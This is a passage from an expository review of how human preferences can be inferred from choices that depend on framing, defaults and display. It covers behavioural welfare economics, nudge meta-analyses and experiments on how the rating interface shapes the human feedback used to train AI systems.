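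Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is in different cases, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on who is judging and when, because people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and even one person's judgment varies between occasions. This claim about complexity is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a sensible account. The main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even the simplest possible sensible account would be only about as simple as its opposite and the pairs in the table.

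The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct account of a person is a single character and every other account is very long, but they would have to know the correct account first. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not help either.

### What a normative assumption adds

In terms of probability, the analyst needs to know how likely the observed behaviour would be if the person had a given reward function:

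P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is how plausible the analyst finds planner p before seeing any behaviour. The behaviour cannot determine these weights, but a normative assumption can set some of them, for example by treating a planner that seeks the worst outcome as practically impossible, or by holding that people choose worse when rushed. Evidence can then favour one reward function over another. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak assumptions would be enough to let the rest be inferred from data.

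Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice has a full house and can lose to Bob only if he holds two particular cards. This is unlikely, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he has the cards. These motives are opposites, but calling is rational under either one. Observers could watch her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, but they would have to make assumptions about how her motives carry over between hands. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest examining her decision process to see whether she is calculating card odds or interpreting Bob's behaviour. For a human, that requires knowing what the brain's internal signals represent.

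The ambiguity matters more when the system that infers preferences also controls the display. If a system shows people manipulative advertisements and they buy the product, it may infer that they like the product. But people could also make the same purchases because the advertisements overrode what they wanted.

People often agree when they judge one another's motives. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose the more systematic assumption of resource rationality, that people make good use of limited time, attention and memory. An analyst who assumes this can rule out the explanation that a person always picks the worst option, and will give more weight to decisions that people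 thought about for longer.

Resource rationality might also help with the passive employee. An employee who uses her time well would spend ten minutes joining a plan worth thousands of dollars to her, so her failure to sign up suggests that she does not much want it. Goldin and Reck use similar reasoning in their estimate based on effort and reward. Such reasoning goes wrong if she is a procrastinator who intends every week to sign up. Armstrong and Mindermann considered the related idea that biases were efficient in the environments where people evolved. They judged it extremely difficult to apply and objected that human goals differ from what evolution selected for.

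### Inferring preferences and biases together

Evans and colleagues had already shown that an algorithm can infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together if its designers specify which biases to look for. The bias they study is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 comes.

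The model's data are the routes people take through a small town to find lunch. One walker heads for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch. A plausible explanation is that she preferred the café, failed to foresee the temptation and gave in to it. Another walker takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, perhaps because she knows her own weakness. But if the longer route passes a closed noodle shop, she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

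The algorithm considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random error, and calculates how probable each makes the observed route. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | route) ∝ P(route | person) × P(person)

In one test, the walker ate doughnuts on two days and went to the café on one. The algorithm assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café, because her behavior on the café day looked like a deliberate effort to avoid temptation. A version that did not model the bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts and attributed the café visit to chance.

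Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's inferences with those of human judges. They first told 120 people that the walker knew the town and showed them earlier trips on which she had chosen the café. These judges rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Another 71 people saw similar routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and ordinary preferences featured more prominently in these than temptation did, and the algorithm's three leading explanations matched this second group's. How people explained a route evidently depended on what they already knew about the walker.

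Fifty people then judged the three lunches, and 54% thought that she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is close to the algorithm's 59% but also compatible with an even split. Still, it shows that many people do not equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one.

The method works on a simple map with one main bias, and its designers chose which biases to include. It also assumes that the walker's real preferences are the ones she would have if she did not discount the future. Making that assumption means picking a side in Bernheim and Rangel's dilemma over whether to trust a choice made in advance or one made in the moment. Models that divide platform users into an impulsive and a deliberate self rely on a similar assumption. Agreement with human judges is weak support for the method if, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, the judges are using shared assumptions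 of their own. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human opinion.

A similar model for the pension could include how an employee treats other forms. If she never changes a default, she is probably passive about the pension too. That would be evidence against the explanation that she values this particular default, but it would not show whether she wants the pension.

### Short hypothetical questions

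An analyst could also ask her, or predict what she would think if asked. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong notes that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment, and that a friend's question, an email or something on television can bring one up. He proposes that an AI system estimate how a person would judge a matter after each of many such brief prompts. The system only predicts her reaction, so she doesn't need to receive the prompt.

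Each imagined prompt is short and is the first she would receive in a period of, say, a week, to keep the system from changing her values while it investigates them. Some prompts raise matters she has never considered, such as what rights a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have. Armstrong expects her answers to conflict depending on phrasing and timing, and to conflict more on unfamiliar questions.

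A reader of the proposal asked whether these questions uncover hidden preferences or force people to make up an answer. Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both, and that the pattern of contradictions is informative. That seems right but incomplete. An employee might say yes to "Would you like your employer to add to your savings?" and no to "Would you give up 3% of your pay until you retire?" The conflict shows which considerations move her, but someone still has to decide how much each answer counts. The proposal supplies many more counterfactual predictions, and each prompt's wording is another display.

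### Whether there is a preference to recover

The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in *Rational Fools* (1977) that people sometimes act from commitment, for instance to a principle, even when it leaves them worse off. Their choices may then reflect what they value without showing what is good for them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a person's ranking of two options after she has considered everything she thinks relevant to their value. A preference in this sense is a judgement behind a choice, and it can rest on false beliefs. Hausman denies that well-being consists of satisfying preferences, but he regards preferences as good evidence about well-being when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. When they are not, he advises economists to "purify" them of mistakes.

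*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises this last step, which many behavioural economists also take. It cites an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much. But the inconsistency does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

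Purification assumes that a consistent preference would remain if an analyst could remove all the errors. Infante and colleagues compare this to imagining a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They test the idea with Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. Suppose that Joe acquires unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control, and learns every relevant fact, including exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may still not determine which is better for him overall. If they do not, he can take the one that catches his eye without making an error in reasoning, so his choice can still depend on the display.

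Hausman replied that Joe's regrets about eating sweets can show that he cares more about his health. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues answer that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he thinks about his waistline in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought only enough money for fruit. Asking him which moment represents his true self does not help if his answer also depends on where he is. Reflective endorsement has the same problem, because people reflect at a particular moment, when some considerations are more vivid than others.

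Hausman also suggested finding out what people prefer in a setting that presents the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that two methods can disagree even when neither is obviously biased. For some pairs of options, people choose one when asked to pick between them but put a higher price on the other.

The objection is persuasive for mugs and cake but does not apply everywhere. Infante and colleagues accept that a household that pays more for the same electricity has probably made a mistake, because price ranks the offers regardless of how anyone perceives them. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification more generally by basing it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together and does not require an inner agent who reasons correctly. This avoids the psychological objection but leaves the mug's value open, because a student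 could make her valuations fit together at either $3 or $7.

### Bernheim's defence of choice

Bernheim and Rangel proposed ranking options only where choices agree. Bernheim has since abandoned the idea of true preferences but still bases welfare on choice. In 2016 he noted that economists often define mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and then infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. He avoids this circular reasoning by defining a mistake as a choice based on a misunderstanding of what an option leads to.

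In Bernheim's example, Norma picks a yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. It actually contains pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red box. Her judgement about the boxes is wrong, and an analyst can discover this by looking inside them. Bernheim sees no evidence that her judgement about the fruit itself could be wrong in this way. An analyst who thinks that she likes bananas too much merely disagrees with her about what makes a good life.

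Bernheim still leaves conflicts among informed choices unresolved. If someone values an object at anywhere from $3 to $5 depending on the display, he concludes only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. In the pension case, the analyst would ask whether the employee understood what each form would do. If she thought automatic enrolment was compulsory, the analyst would disregard her failure to opt out. If she understood both forms and followed both defaults, her choices do not show which option she prefers.

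In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden maintains that most welfare economics of this kind still relies on an inner rational agent, and he gives people's opportunities priority over their welfare. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, answers Sugden's criticisms and points to limitations in Sugden's alternative. The two are closer on what choices reveal than their exchange suggests, because Bernheim no longer needs a consistent preference behind every choice. But he must still distinguish misunderstanding an option from weighing it differently, and an employee who has read the pension booklet but cannot imagine being seventy seems to be doing both.

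### Preferences constructed when someone asks

Bernheim's change of mind owes much to a thesis from psychology that people often construct a preference when they have to choose or answer, rather than retrieve one they already had. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gathered much of the evidence in *The Construction of Preference* (2006). They had earlier shown that people would choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, and then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. If choosing draws attention to the odds and pricing draws attention to the size of the prize, the two tasks produce different preferences.

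Bernheim finds it more convincing that people form overall judgments when asked than that they keep a ranking stored in their heads. At a given moment he may be worried about money, pleased with his work, enjoying a glass of wine and bothered by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how well he is doing. He combines these feelings only when someone asks, and the weights he gives them can depend on the circumstances.

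This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which concerns a person who has a reward function that is hard to find. If she constructs her preference on the spot, she may have had none before she saw the form. A perfect model of her choices would then miss no fact about her preference between the pension and the pay, because no such fact would exist apart from the displays.

Constructed preferences need not be arbitrary. Someone who weighs similar things in similar ways will construct the same preference each time, as the pension firm's consistent choosers presumably would. But the thesis gives reason to doubt that any one neutral display would reveal what everybody really wants. It also suggests that a person whose choice changes with the display may have been undecided rather than mistaken.

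### Preferences as a target for AI

Developers who train a reward model on people's comparisons usually assume that there is something stable for it to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the wider outlook behind this assumption "preferentist". Its adherents model people as approximately maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, treat maximising expected utility as the standard of rationality, and call an AI system aligned if it satisfies the preferences of a person or the combined preferences of a group.

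One objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that a preference contains too little information. It shows that someone ranks one thing above another, but not why. Two raters may both prefer the first of two answers, one because it is honest and the other because it is short. A model can predict both choices perfectly, but this doesn't establish what either rater would think of a long, honest answer. More comparisons would distinguish these two raters. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to extend people's preferences to new cases in ways those people would endorse, and they think this requires the reasons and concepts behind the rankings, such as honesty or helpfulness.

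Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people can always put their values on one scale. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security without political freedom. She may find neither option better, yet not regard them as equal. A reward model has to give each option a number, so it can only represent one option as better or the two as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in stages: a person evaluates the options by several standards, combines the evaluations where she can, and then acts. They also propose that general-purpose assistants be designed to meet standards suited to their role, negotiated by the people affected, rather than to satisfy preferences.

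Their paper is a broad research agenda, and they say they do not offer a decisive argument for any single thesis. Standards for a good assistant would also have to come from what people say and choose, so the wording of the questions could affect those standards too. But the proposal at least opens the normative assumptions to discussion, whereas a reward model leaves them implicit in how its developers collected and fitted the comparisons.

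Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how common these assumptions are. They started from four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. The table gives their main results, along with how often the readers agreed and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

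| Finding | Papers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Describes values thinly, without social context | 66% | 53% | 0.24 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

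The result for preferences is among the more reliable, but the last two results are shaky. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the rates they list for fifteen questions average 70%. Their sample is also biased towards the finding, because papers that cite the founding work on human feedback are likely to use preferences. A search that started from moral philosophy or law would probably have found fewer that do. The audit is therefore good evidence about one influential line of research but weaker evidence about value alignment as a whole.

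The 79% figure may be more informative, even if readers disagreed about some papers. Proxies are normal in science, but researchers who do not describe what a proxy stands for cannot check how well it does so. Some researchers are careful to describe it. Smart and colleagues quote the developers of an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, who wrote that their procedure matched the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to human values in general.

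### The case for preference-based proxies

A developer could accept most of these criticisms and still have good reasons to use predicted choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers everything a person does, including what she tells an interviewer and what she concludes after a week's reflection, so any other measure of her values would need normative assumptions too. Choices at least come from the person concerned. Bernheim argues that this matters because nobody else has direct access to her experience, and because it is her life. Asking whether Norma would choose a salad over a sandwich also replaces a dispute about what is good for her with a question that evidence can answer. If analysts ignored her choices, they would have to rely on somebody else's opinion.

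Inferring values from choices requires an assumption, but not every such assumption is doubtful. Nobody seriously believes that people want to overpay for electricity or that they dread everything they do. If raters prefer a wrong answer to a sum because it appeared first, few would dispute that they made a mistake. Many requests to AI systems are probably more like the sum than like Joe's cake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale.

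The case for inferring preferences from choices is strongest when people understand the options, choose for themselves and choose the same way under different displays. An employee who would join the pension plan whether or not enrolment is the default, and who knows what it costs her, gives good evidence that she wants it. Where choices conflict, a developer can follow Bernheim and report a range of values, or leave the options unranked. A standard reward model does neither, because it gives each answer a single score.

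## Experiments that change the display of everyday choices

Experiments can show how many people would choose differently if the display changed. Researchers assign people to displays at random, so any difference in the groups' choices that is too large to be due to chance comes from the display.

Most of these experiments report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Under a common conversion for yes-or-no choices, an effect of 0.2 raises an option's share from 50% to 59%, one of 0.5 raises it to 71%, and one of 0.8 raises it to 81%. The new default at the pension firm had an effect of about 1.0.

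### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against an imaginary disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read the same outcomes described as deaths, so that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group 72% chose the certain programme, compared with only 22% in the second. If the two groups were alike, at least half the participants would have chosen differently under the other wording.

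The psychologist David Mandel objected that the two descriptions are not quite equivalent. "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200, which would make the certain programme sound better than when it is described as "400 people will die". *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013) repeated the experiment with precise numbers and still found the effect.

FORRT's *Framing Effect*, a teaching page from an open-science organisation, describes a much larger test, the Many Labs project, in which 36 laboratories on three continents gave the disease problem to more than 6,000 people. The effect appeared again but was roughly half as large as in 1981. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, a catalogue of replications, includes a 2021 study in which it made no difference whether the disease was real or hypothetical. The direction of the effect is therefore well established, but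 a forecast based on the original 50-point gap would have overestimated the later gaps.

### What the wording gives away

People who respond to wording may be using it as a clue. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that two descriptions with the same literal meaning can carry different information, because listeners can consider why the speaker chose one over the other. For example, people tend to call a 500 ml glass holding 250 ml of water half full if it was empty before and half empty if it was full. Someone who hears "half full" can therefore reasonably guess that the glass was empty earlier.

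The same reasoning applies to minced beef, which people rate more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that "lean" may just have pleasant associations, which would make the higher rating a bias, or that shoppers may infer that beef is usually less lean, which would mean they have learned something relevant. Sher and McKenzie conclude that a framing effect is evidence of irrationality only if nobody could draw a relevant inference from the choice of words.

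Giving the speaker a motive to mislead can separate the explanations. In an experiment reported by Leong (2018), speaker and listener competed. Speakers stopped choosing words according to what was usual or expected, and listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from different words. A pleasant association should have affected listeners whatever the speaker's motives, so this result favours inference. However, it comes from a conference poster and concerns descriptions of a single attribute, not choices between gambles with human lives.

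Sher and McKenzie's argument implies that some display effects are not errors, but it doesn't make the choices easier to interpret. A patient who agrees to an operation because her surgeon mentioned survival rather than mortality may have reasoned well, but her consent then partly reflects her guess about what the surgeon thinks. Such guesses also make it harder to apply predictions from one setting to another. A model fitted to choices made on a trusted doctor's advice could overestimate the effect of the same words in an advertisement.

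### Choosing and pricing

Lichtenstein and Slovic's preference reversals involve a larger change, because the researcher asks a different question about the same options. In a later version of the experiment, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott offered one bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1, and another with an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the first bet when they have to pick one, but ask a higher price to sell the second than to sell the first.

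In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, published in 1971, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the other bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Careless answers would likely produce reversals in both directions, but the opposite reversal was rare. Grether and Plott suspected that people had not thought carefully enough about imaginary bets, so they paid some participants according to the outcomes. Most participants who chose the safer bet still put a higher price on the other one.

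An analyst who saw only the choices would conclude that most people are cautious, while one who saw only the prices would conclude that they are attracted to large prizes. Whether pricing is a display of the choice or a separate task is debatable, but a model trained only on choices or only on prices has to be tested on the other before anyone uses it to predict both.

### Defaults

Defaults have the most consistent record of any widely tested display. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to 77%.

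Effects vary widely around the average. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* that 17% of the default studies in one meta-analysis found no effect and 3.5% found a negative one. When researchers ran the same default experiment on 11 groups of participants, ten showed a significant effect, but its size ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. In one hospital study, 63% of patients who had to make their own colonoscopy appointment attended, and patients who received a letter with an appointment already booked were 22% less likely to attend.

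Some of the variation depends on how people interpret the default. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects where people could take the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. The recommendation explanation is a version of Sher and McKenzie's argument.

*The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer. Extra time thus seems to turn some display-sensitive people into consistent choosers, as Goldin and Reck's decision quality instrument requires.

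### Prices that include the tax

In most American shops the shelf price leaves out sales tax, which the cashier adds at the till. In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) tagged 750 products in a grocery store with their tax-inclusive prices for three weeks. Demand for those products fell by about 8% compared with other products and with nearby stores.

The tags did not change what anyone paid. A shopper who already took the tax into account had no reason to buy less, so the fall in purchases suggests that many shoppers had been ignoring it. Unfamiliar tags might also have put people off, but Chetty and colleagues found a similar pattern without any new tags. When American states raised excise taxes on alcohol, which are part of the shelf price, people cut their drinking significantly more than when states raised sales taxes. The state comparison is not randomised, but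 its weaknesses differ from those of the store experiment, which makes the shared result more convincing.

Shoppers may have known about the tax and overlooked it, or they may not have known about it. A later article with nearly the same title, *Salience and taxation* (2012), uses a survey from the original study in which 20% of shoppers wrongly believed that toothpaste was free of sales tax. It calculates that correcting such beliefs explains 31% of the fall in sales. Inattention would then account for about 5.5 of the 8 percentage points.

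Either way, the shoppers were mistaken about what they would pay, and Bernheim's definition covers this kind of mistake. The tags are also a relatively uncontroversial standard for judging the earlier choices, since few people would say they prefer not to know the price.

### Light bulbs and the informed choice

The tax experiment compared different groups of purchases. To measure individual mistakes, a researcher would want to see the same person choose before and after learning the relevant facts. If w is the most that person i would pay for one product over another, her estimated mistake is

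bᵢ = wᵢ(informed) − wᵢ(ordinary)

*Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) applied this method to light bulbs. Compact fluorescent bulbs cost more than incandescent ones but use much less electricity, and shoppers may overlook the saving. In an online experiment, participants chose between the two at a series of prices, received information about running costs, and then chose again. The information raised what they would pay for the fluorescent bulb by a little over $2 on average. In a second experiment, customers received similar information in shops, but it had no detectable effect on purchases. The combined sample was 2,620, according to *The Lightbulb Paradox*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials.

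Measuring each person's mistake matters because different policies affect different people. Suppose that a fluorescent bulb costs $3 more than an incandescent one. Ann would pay $1 extra for it before she sees the running costs and $4 extra afterwards. A $2 subsidy leads her to buy it even without seeing them, and she is better off by her informed valuation. Ben dislikes the fluorescent bulb's light. He values it at $2 less than the incandescent bulb before he sees the running costs and $1 less afterwards. The subsidy does not change his choice, but a ban on incandescent bulbs would make him pay $3 more for something he values at $1 less, a loss of $4. Both made a mistake about running costs, but correcting it would change only Ann's purchase.

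Allcott and Taubinsky conclude that a moderate subsidy may make people better off, but poor information and inattention do not by themselves justify a ban. This conclusion rests on the normative assumption that the informed choice is the correct one. That choice may depend on which facts the researchers decided to show. A page about running costs draws attention to money, and a page about the colour of the light or the mercury in fluorescent bulbs might have produced a different "informed" choice. Participants may also take a page about savings as a hint that they ought to buy the efficient bulb.

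Information also leaves some biases in place. A shopper who knows how much electricity she would save may still give too little weight to next year's bills, and the experiment would then underestimate her mistake. Even so, the method has a clear advantage over declaring that people ought to buy efficient bulbs, because anyone who objects to the informed display can point to what is missing and rerun the experiment.

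### How large display effects are in general

In economics and psychology, a "nudge" is a change in how a choice is set up that leaves people free to choose as before. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined 447 effects from 212 publications. They first reported an average effect of 0.45 and later corrected it to 0.43. Changes to the structure of a choice, including defaults, had larger effects than new information or reminders.

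Not all of these nudges are displays. The collection includes plans in which people commit themselves in advance, and a cafeteria study in which customers ate more on days when the staff served larger portions, which are different options rather than different displays of the same option. The cafeteria study had an effect size of d = 3.08, which Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) attributes to the way its researchers measured eating. Customers who cleared their plates all received the same maximum score, so the standard deviation was very small, and dividing by it produced a very large d. The effect was about 0.8 when measured by calories in the whole meal.

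A bigger dispute concerns unpublished results. If researchers mostly publish successful nudges, the published average will be too high, and small studies will show larger effects than big ones, as they do here. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) averaged over several statistical models of this publication bias and reduced the estimate from 0.43 to 0.04. The estimate for information nudges fell from 0.25 to zero, and the estimate for structural nudges fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a credible interval from zero to 0.43. The title is easy to misread as evidence that the average effect is zero, but the data were about equally compatible with a zero average and a nonzero one. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, they got an average of 0.11 and weak evidence of an effect.

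Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got estimates of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They named defaults as one of the few exceptions to the claim in their title.

Replication Index, a blog on the credibility of research, disputes what these near-zero averages mean. The selection models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published effects are positive, a curve centred near zero fits only if a great many negative results went unpublished. The published results would fit equally well if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones, so they can't settle which is true. Replication Index's own method uses only positive results. It estimates their average true effect at 0.37, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60, and predicts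 that 72% of the significant ones would be significant again in an exact repeat. These estimates are a good reason not to conclude that nudges never work, but they leave out negative results, so they can't show how often nudges backfire.

Better evidence comes from organisations that keep a record of every trial they run. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos. They obtained 126 trials, covering 23 million people, from two teams that test nudges for American public bodies. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. Part of the journal figure comes from one doubtful study, in which a sign about the price of organic bananas appeared to raise their share of sales from 25% to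 76%. Without that study, the journal average drops to 6.4 points, according to Data Colada, a blog that checks published research.

Behavioral Scientist's *Making Sense of the “Do Nudges Work?” Debate* cites the government trials as evidence that nudges have real effects even without publication bias. These trials mostly tested letters, reminders and simpler forms. The main comparison excludes changes of default, so the 1.4-point effect can't be used to estimate the effect of changing a default.

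Recent syntheses cover more studies but have not settled the argument. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 paper on self-regulation, reports a study by Hu and colleagues that combined 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies. The average effect of 0.27 barely changed under one correction for publication bias and fell almost to zero under another. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) drew on 269 meta-analyses, but it included financial incentives as well as nudges. Szaszi and colleagues' 2025 review also cites an average for preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to their analysis in advance and so have less room to search for a positive result.

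| Evidence | Average effect as reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 447 published effects, corrected by Maier and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| The same effects, corrected by Szaszi and colleagues | 0.43 | −0.01, 0.07 or 0.08 |
| 14 meta-analyses, combined by Hu and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.29 or 0.004 |
| 269 meta-analyses, combined by Kaiser and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Preregistered nudge studies | 0.23 | No correction |

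The preregistered figure is probably the most useful of these for someone planning a new experiment, because it depends least on guesses about missing results. But Data Colada rejects averaging such different studies at all, with or without a correction. That objection is hard to answer for anyone who wants to predict choices under a particular display, because an average over cafeteria portions, tax letters and organ donation doesn't describe the effect in any one of them.

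### Predicting the effect of a new display

Variation between studies limits prediction more than the size of the average effect does. Szaszi and colleagues calculated in 2022 that, if publication bias is severe, 95% of nudge effects lie within 1.00 of an average of 0.08. If half of people now choose an option, the forecast share choosing it after a nudge would range from 16% to 88%. Some of this spread may come from publication bias, and a forecaster who knows which nudge is planned can make a better forecast.

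The direction of a new default's effect is fairly safe to predict, since about four in five of the studies behind the figures above found the intended effect. The effects of gain and loss wording have recurred across laboratories and countries, and preference reversals have persisted with real money at stake. The size of an effect is harder to predict. Even the same default experiment gave effects that differed more than fourfold when repeated on different groups.

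Messages about what other people do are less dependable. British tax officials collected millions of pounds more after telling people in reminder letters that nine out of ten pay on time, but Szaszi and colleagues warn in their 2025 review that such messages can fail with another population or at another time. They also report that experts struggle to predict how well a nudge will work, even when they know the population, the setting and the details of the design. Anyone who wants to automate such predictions therefore needs to test them on settings that were not in the model's training data.

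*Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research that identifies one condition that helps predict whether a nudge will influence people. A nudge's influence depended on whether people already wanted the option it favoured, but not on whether they decided quickly or deliberately, or on whether anyone told them about the nudge. To use this finding, a forecaster would need to know what people wanted before they saw the display, which is what analysts hope to infer from the choices.

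## Experiments with people who judge AI answers

The people whose choices train AI systems also choose under a display. A rater typically sees a prompt with two answers side by side and picks one to answer a question such as "Which response is better?" Some screens also offer a tie or a "can't tell" button. The screen's designer decides how to word the question, which answer goes on the left, what information appears beside the answers and what raters learn before they start.

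All of these can change while the answers stay the same, so they are part of the display. Length and formatting are harder to classify. Removing bold type from an answer doesn't change its content, but halving its length usually does. A rater who prefers the longer answer may like how thorough it looks, or may have learned more from it.

In ordinary rating work, nobody can check a choice against the rater's values because nobody knows them. One group of researchers avoided this problem by inventing values and teaching them to the participants.

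### A delivery task with known values

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people learn a simple game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. The trip ends when the van reaches its destination, which adds 50 points, or hits a sheep, which subtracts 50. Participants drove the van until they knew the scoring. They then watched pairs of short clips, most three moves long, and chose one from each pair.

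Even with known points, there is more than one sensible way to judge a clip. Its partial return is the sum of the points the van collects during the clip. Its regret is the amount by which the clip lowers the best total the van could have reached:

regret = V*(start) − (points in the clip + V*(end))

Here V* is the highest total the van can still collect from a given square. Suppose the van starts six moves from the destination. Its best total is 45, because the first five moves lose one point each and the last earns 50. One clip shows the van driving three squares towards the destination, and the other shows it driving three squares away and picking up a coin on the last.

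| Clip | Points in the clip | Best total still to come | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −3 | 48 | 45 − 45 = 0 |
| Away from it, with a coin | −2 | 42 | 45 − 40 = 5 |

Partial return favours the detour by one point, and regret favours the direct route by five. Both rules convert the difference into a probability with the logistic curve used in the Bradley-Terry model. If the points are not scaled first, partial return predicts that 73% of people choose the detour, and regret predicts that more than 99% choose the direct route.

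Nearly all developers who trained systems on comparisons of this kind had assumed partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead. They pointed out that partial return can be higher for a car that is about to hit a wall than for one that has just escaped with a scrape, because the points for the crash have not yet been deducted. Regret predicted people's choices in the delivery game better, though it assumes that viewers can recognise good driving.

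### Showing a number, training people and changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could make people follow one rule or the other without changing the points. They tried three changes to the rating procedure and compared each with an unchanged version.

In the simplest experiment, the screen showed each clip's partial return or its regret, and the researchers didn't tell participants to use the number. Nobody knows the true points in real rating work, so these numbers couldn't be shown there, and the experiment only tests how far people's choices can be shifted. In the training experiment, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised choosing by it and received feedback. In the question experiment, only the wording of the question changed. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better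 immediate outcomes?", meant to favour partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to favour regret.

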